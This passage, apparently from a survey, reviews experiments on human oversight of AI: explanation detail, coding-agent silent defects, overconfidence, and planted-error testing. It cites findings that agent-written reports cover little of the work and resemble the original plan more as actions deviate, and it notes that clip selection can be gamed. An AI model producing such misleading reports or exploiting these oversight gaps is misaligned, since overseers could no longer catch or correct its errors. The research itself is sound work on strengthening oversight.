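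This is encouraging because the score uses only the policy's actions, so errors in its values can't distort the choice of scenes. But the method was compared with deliberately worse summaries, which doesn't show that it beats random clips or HIGHLIGHTS. Participants also chose between two scenes already paused for them, whereas a real driver has to notice the problem in time. And as with simulatability, a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that the summary showed the parcel robot's stall.

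Menkes and colleagues also propose two scores that they haven't tested on people. Both are based on separately trained value networks, which learn from the policy's recorded runs and so would have little basis for estimating values in situations missing from those runs.

In a pilot study, people who saw a collision in a summary tended to match the summary with any agent that collided, regardless of speed or lane changes. One dramatic clip can evidently make viewers overlook the others. A caption such as "happens on 1 run in 200" would help, and Amir and Amir also recommend telling viewers how likely each scene is.

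### Progressive disclosure and the default level

The overseer sees one level of detail first, however the details are selected, and may never look at another. Springer and Whittaker studied this in *Progressive Disclosure* with the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also colored each word according to its effect on the rating. Both used the same simple model, which added up weights for 600 words and was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

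The researchers analyzed responses from 74 people who tried both the gauge alone and the version with colored words. Beforehand, people expected the version with colored words to be slightly more accurate. Afterward, their preferences split evenly. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the gauge alone said it took the context of their writing into account, which neither version did. The colors had exposed the program's mistakes, such as marking "isolated" as unimportant in an account of a painful experience. People who saw only the gauge couldn't see such mistakes and assumed the program was more sophisticated than it was.

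In a second study, of 12 students, more detail caused its own confusion. Several students thought the program was wrong to count "I" as slightly negative, although psychologists have linked frequent use of the word to low mood. Others thought the colors contradicted the gauge, because they counted green words without realizing that one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

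Springer and Whittaker therefore propose revealing detail in steps. The first press of a button would give a one-sentence explanation, the second would show the few most influential words, and later presses would show the remaining words and information about the model. They didn't test this sequence. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested progressive disclosure with 32 people who read about the data behind an AI system. It made people feel they learned more but didn't effectively reduce their mental effort. Participants preferred detailed explanations even though these took more effort.

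The case for a coarse default is therefore weaker, at least for readers with time. Springer and Whittaker also see a benefit in simple feedback hiding possible errors while users form a first idea of the system. Hiding errors may be acceptable in a mood gauge, but an overseer's job is to find them. Her default view can be short, but it should include the description's known failure rate and any flags, since those give her a reason to open the next level.

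### Control over the selection

Whoever selects the clips also controls what overseers see of the policy. Sports scouts' highlight videos tend to show only a player's successes, as Amir and Amir note, and a developer seeking approval for a policy has an incentive to do the same. Even random selection is easy to manipulate. Suppose a robot fails in one clip out of five. A random set of five clips has a 33% chance of showing no failures. A developer who draws ten sets and submits the best has a 98% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and can truthfully say that a program picked the clips at random.

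Language-model agents often choose which parts of their work to show, because they write the reports that users read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions. The average report referred to about one action in eleven. Summaries are meant to leave things out, but the reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction, so a user couldn't tell from a report's coverage that something had gone wrong.

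Reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed further from that plan. The study does not show that agents intend to mislead, but the effect on an overseer is much the same, because reports become less informative about deviations as deviations increase. An overseer who compared the report with the plan would be wrongly reassured that the agent had followed it.

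A program that checks reports against logs can also be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small 2025 model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether the log supported each claim. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66 and a human coder accepted 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how many claims in the reports were false.

An overseer can limit this power by agreeing on the scoring rule before anyone has seen the runs and by drawing the random clips herself. To draw them, she needs the complete log, recorded by software that neither the agent nor the developer can edit. Otherwise someone could remove the bad runs first.

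## Experiments on how people supervise with simple and detailed explanations

Even with an honest log and well-chosen scenes, the overseer still has to read what she is given and judge it correctly. Most experiments on this have used simpler material than learned policies, such as apartment prices, song recommendations and short programs. They suggest that understanding a system and noticing its mistakes are different skills, and that the same explanation can help people understand a system while making them worse at noticing its mistakes.

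### Soundness, completeness and length

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between the soundness and completeness of an explanation. An explanation is sound to the extent that its statements are true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. The terms come from logic, but here they are matters of degree, unlike in the proofs about abstract agent programs. "The parcel robot takes the ramp when the door is locked" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the stall. "The robot always gets there" is unsound.

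Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight songs that a recommender picked for them, and received paper explanations of how it worked. The recommender chose artists by finding similar listeners, then chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees. To reduce soundness, the researchers replaced the 100 trees in the explanation with a single tree that imitated them, or with a tree that tested only one feature, such as loudness. To reduce completeness, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out some of the other explanation sheets, including a flowchart of the whole process. They scored each person's understanding as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

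| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust |
| Low | High | Second-best average understanding, but the three lowest trust ratings |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores near the bottom |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores, and a poor return on effort in participants' own ratings |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to do best. Each group had only four or five people, so the ranking is suggestive at most, but the participants' remarks help explain it. One person with the one-feature explanation couldn't understand why it kept coming back to loudness, and she lost trust in it because it was oversimplified. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or wanted more detail about twice as often as the others (7.0 times each, compared with 3.3).

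Participants consulted the sheet about the current song constantly and the flowchart rarely. But half of those who used the flowchart later described the process correctly, a higher rate than for any other sheet. The researchers therefore suggest starting with a concrete case and letting people "drill up" to the general account, which reverses the usual coarse-to-fine order. Some participants also saw how confident the recommender was about each song, but only two mentioned it. Overseers could easily ignore a failure rate printed on a state map too.

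Much larger experiments found that showing people more of a model can make its output harder for them to predict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 crowd workers priced apartments, most with help from a formula. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw how many dollars the formula added or subtracted for each feature, while others saw only the final price. For ordinary apartments, all versions gave the same prices, so any difference between the groups came from the display.

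In the first experiment, participants guessed the formula's price before seeing it. Their average errors, for apartments that cost about $1.2 million, were as follows:

| Formula | Workings visible | Workings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Seeing the short formula helped a lot. The group that saw the long formula did worst, although it had everything it needed to calculate the answer.

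Lage and colleagues studied a related question in 2019 using sets of if-then rules. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' summary, how well people could predict the rules' output depended on the size of the set and the number of "cognitive chunks", roughly the separate ideas a reader has to keep in mind. Two state maps with the same number of regions could therefore take very different amounts of effort to read.

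These findings are compatible with the music study. Its participants had up to two hours and needed only a general grasp of the recommender, whereas the apartment task required arithmetic. A full explanation may help an overseer understand what kind of system she has, but only slow her down when she has to predict its next output.

### Clear models and large mistakes

Being able to predict the formula's prices didn't help people correct its mistakes. Each experiment included unusual apartments near the end. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula's workings gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to be better at catching the error.

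That apartment was invented, so it had no true price. But the test also included a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and there too people who saw the workings gave less accurate estimates. People who had no formula gave the best estimates for it, though they did worst on ordinary apartments.

The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which about 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the formula. It returned in the fourth experiment, which had 800 participants. As a possible remedy, the researchers randomly chose some of them to receive a warning whenever an apartment's features were unusual. The table gives the participants' average prices in millions of dollars. Lower is better because the formula's prices were too high.

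| Apartment | Workings visible | Workings hidden | Visible, with warning | Hidden, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

With the warning, seeing the workings no longer made a significant difference. The researchers attribute the harm to the workings drawing attention away from the apartment itself. They also suspected that people in the first two experiments had anchored on their own guesses of the price the formula would give. Anchoring can't fully explain the harm, because it still occurred in the fourth experiment, where nobody made such guesses.

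People who couldn't see the formula's workings had guessed that it would give the odd apartment a lower price than it did, apparently assuming that it would allow for the strange layout. They were wrong about the formula but less inclined to accept its mistake. This is a problem for using simulatability as a test of understanding, because the group that predicted the formula best was no better at catching its errors. An overseer's ability to catch errors therefore needs to be tested separately.

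### Levels chosen by a robot

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020), in *Are We On The Same Page*, tested explanations that a robot arranged in levels. Crowd workers imagined being trapped in an office building after an earthquake, with a robot guiding them out by an unexpected route. The robot started with a general reason, such as a power cut. It gave details, such as a keypad-locked door or a dead elevator, only where its model of the person indicated they were needed. Two comparison methods gave individual details instead, one in an order meant to help learning and the other spread out over the journey.

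| Measure | Levels | Spread over the journey | Ordered details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations per scenario | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Answers that matched the robot's plan | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Actions people found questionable | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |

The researchers made three of the robot's 36 actions random. People who got the explanations in levels came closest to questioning three actions, and they also reported the lowest mental demand.

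These results have three weaknesses. The version with levels gave half as many explanations, and this brevity alone might explain why it did better. The researchers recruited 68 people and used 54 responses, but the paper also reports 54 responses for just the version with levels, so the sizes of the other groups are unclear. They also excluded anyone who took more than four minutes, which could have removed people who were struggling with the longer versions.

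The robot also chose the level, so the study can't show what people gain from choosing it themselves. An experimenter could test this with pairs of people. One would open and close levels freely, and the other would see the same levels at the same moments without choosing them. Because both would see the same content, a difference in accuracy within pairs would come from control over the levels. The CAPS, Sokoban and Magentic-UI studies didn't make this comparison. The experiment that compared continuous text with answers on demand came closer, but people who asked questions saw only the answers they had asked for, so content and control changed together.

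### Silent defects

Adjusting the level of detail helps only if overseers know when a short description isn't enough, whoever controls the level. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the check.

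A passed check is about the least detailed description possible, but participants could get every finer level of detail by reading the code, running it on their own inputs and questioning the agent. The instructions stated that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants readily identified the visible defects. They had little choice, since they couldn't hand in the code until the check passed. Silent defects were much harder. The researchers traced how far each attempt got, in a first round of three tasks and a second round of three more:

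| Stage reached with a silent defect | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 (28%) | 18 (51%) |

Participants left 43 silent defects unfixed, and in 37 of those cases they had done more than the required check. In 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 5 they investigated the wrong risk, in another 5 they produced evidence of the defect but misread it, and in 4 they saw the defect but failed to repair it. In the other 6 they relied on the required check alone.

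One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a sensible-looking test with a canceled charge would necessarily reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Access to more detail does little to help people unless they have an idea of what might be wrong.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who were far more experienced (13 had programmed for at least seven years) but described similar habits. Many treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, and one argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. They also skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd, and they tended to trust the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a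 month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit".

These habits depended on the stakes. A developer whose code fed into a larger system approved every line individually, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Some developers also gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. That is a reasonable check if the agents make different mistakes, but agents built on similar models may make the same ones.

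### Confidence without accuracy

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had little sense of when they had failed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the silent defects they left unfixed. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 for unfixed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones. They then learned how their first three programs had done, but their confidence barely changed in the second round. The Magentic-UI study of linked overviews found a similar problem, with people more confident about the errors they missed.

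One cause is that some checks feel informative but aren't. In the coding study, half of the programs that passed the automatic check at the first attempt were defective. If rerunning the supplied example gives the expected result with or without the defect, the chance of a defect is still 50% after ten reruns. Passing a targeted test that exposes the defect nine times in ten would cut that chance to about 9%. Passing either test feels the same to the participant, because she tried something and it worked.

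Another cause is that people stop looking too early. Bounded rationality is the idea that people have limited time, information and attention, so they settle for an option that seems good enough instead of comparing them all. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, used this idea to study 119 people with machine learning experience, who answered questions about a dataset and a model. Some worked with ordinary code, and others had tools that explained the model in charts. Those with static charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without such tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Apparently, they found a plausible answer in a chart early on and accepted it.

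The researchers hoped interactive tools would make people think harder. People who used them reported more effort but still settled for inaccurate answers. This is discouraging for explanations with adjustable detail, although these were general tools for exploring data and didn't offer a series of levels. In exploratory analyses, lower confidence and greater skepticism were associated with more accurate answers.

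*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments, with 6,698 people, on how jargon affects satisfaction with explanations. Some explanations were circular, such as the claim that crushed candy gives off light because crushing it can result in light. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" raised average satisfaction from about 2.8 to 3.5 points without making the explanation easier to understand. Invented words had a similar effect. Readers assumed that the technical term filled a gap they would otherwise have noticed. When the explanation was already complete, jargon didn't raise satisfaction.

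People could easily make the same mistake with descriptions of networks, although the study wasn't about AI. "The agent refused because its refusal feature was active" sounds like an explanation but is nearly circular. An overseer who finds it satisfying sees no reason to ask what activated the feature.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more useful than their reported confidence. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 for silent defects that participants fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. The rating was informative only when compared with the person's usual rating, because some people rate themselves highly whatever they do. A supervisor could therefore learn more by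 asking "did you check this one as carefully as usual?" than by asking "are you sure?"

### Warnings, predictions and planted errors

Of the remedies researchers have proposed, warnings about unusual cases have the best evidence, because the apartment study assigned them at random to hundreds of people. They also suit the parcel robot, whose low battery is dangerous partly because it is rare. But a program can flag only what it can recognize as unusual, and it would have missed the refund defect because neither the code nor the request looked strange.

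Another remedy is for the overseer to record her own judgment before she sees the system's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this to prevent anchoring. The third apartment experiment is encouraging but isn't a direct test, because it also differed from the first two in other ways. Writing down a price takes seconds, whereas predicting what a coding agent should produce could take as long as doing the work. A quicker version would be to write down one case that the code must get right, such as a charge with a full refund, before looking at the agent's tests. If the code gets that case wrong, she also has a specific foil to ask about.

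Asking people to write their own explanation seems to help protect them against empty ones. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, satisfaction with circular explanations that contained jargon fell by 0.42 points after readers tried to write their own. Satisfaction with circular explanations in plain words didn't fall, so the exercise mainly removed the false impression created by jargon. A follow-up question that couldn't be answered from the explanation also reduced the effect of jargon. The experiments didn't measure whether people went on to catch more errors after these changes in ratings.

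Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing overseers directly by inserting known mistakes into an agent's output and treating a missed one as a sign that the overseer needs a break or more training. They argue for a range of such measures but don't report a trial of them. The closest evidence comes from the coding study, in which participants faced many planted defects and received feedback on their results halfway through. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mostly because they chose better checks and interpreted the output of those checks more accurately. But no group went without the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

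Any benefit from an obvious error may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it is right, finding a planted error may not keep an overseer more alert for long.

Planted errors are a good test of overseers only if they resemble real ones. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in the hardest task, so an organization that planted errors like the refund defect would overestimate how well its overseers catch harder errors. Planting only a few errors can also mislead, because an overseer who misses a quarter of all errors still has a 24% chance of catching five planted ones in a row. The organization must keep a list of the errors it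 plants so that it can remove any the overseer misses.

Review time is a less intrusive measure. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start gaming the measure, which an overseer could do by leaving the review window open.

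### From volunteers to trained overseers

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student, a crowd worker or a technology employee, and few had any training in oversight, which probably affected some of the results. A real estate agent would notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment faster than most crowd workers would. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups were small, but the trend is consistent with the idea that people who know the subject know better where to look. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

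Expertise doesn't remove the problem, since even the advanced programmers left more than two-fifths of the silent defects in place. Kaur and colleagues' participants worked with machine learning, and neither prior experience nor a more accurate understanding of their tools stopped them from settling for poor answers. The experienced developers' trust when working in unfamiliar programming languages suggests that expertise protects people only in their own field, and a general-purpose agent will often work outside its overseer's field.

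Motivation and working conditions also differ. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt low-stakes and he would have checked more if they had mattered. A trained overseer accountable for the outcome might do better. But four of the six programs in that study were faulty, and another participant grew suspicious enough after the first round to look for traps. Someone who supervises a reliable agent for months may see hundreds of good results for each bad one, and has far less to keep her alert. The experiments also lasted hours at most, so they provide little evidence about fatigue or about skills that decline with disuse.

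The direction of an effect therefore seems more likely to carry over than its size. Experts also have limited attention, so a long display can probably distract a trained overseer from an odd case, but the share of silent errors she catches can't be assumed to be 39%. An organization that needs that figure has to measure it with its own overseers and system. If the system makes one serious error in 100 runs, collecting 30 real errors requires reviewing about 3,000 runs, and the collection won't include errors that everyone missed. Planted errors avoid both problems, so they may be more useful for measuring overseers' performance than for keeping overseers alert.
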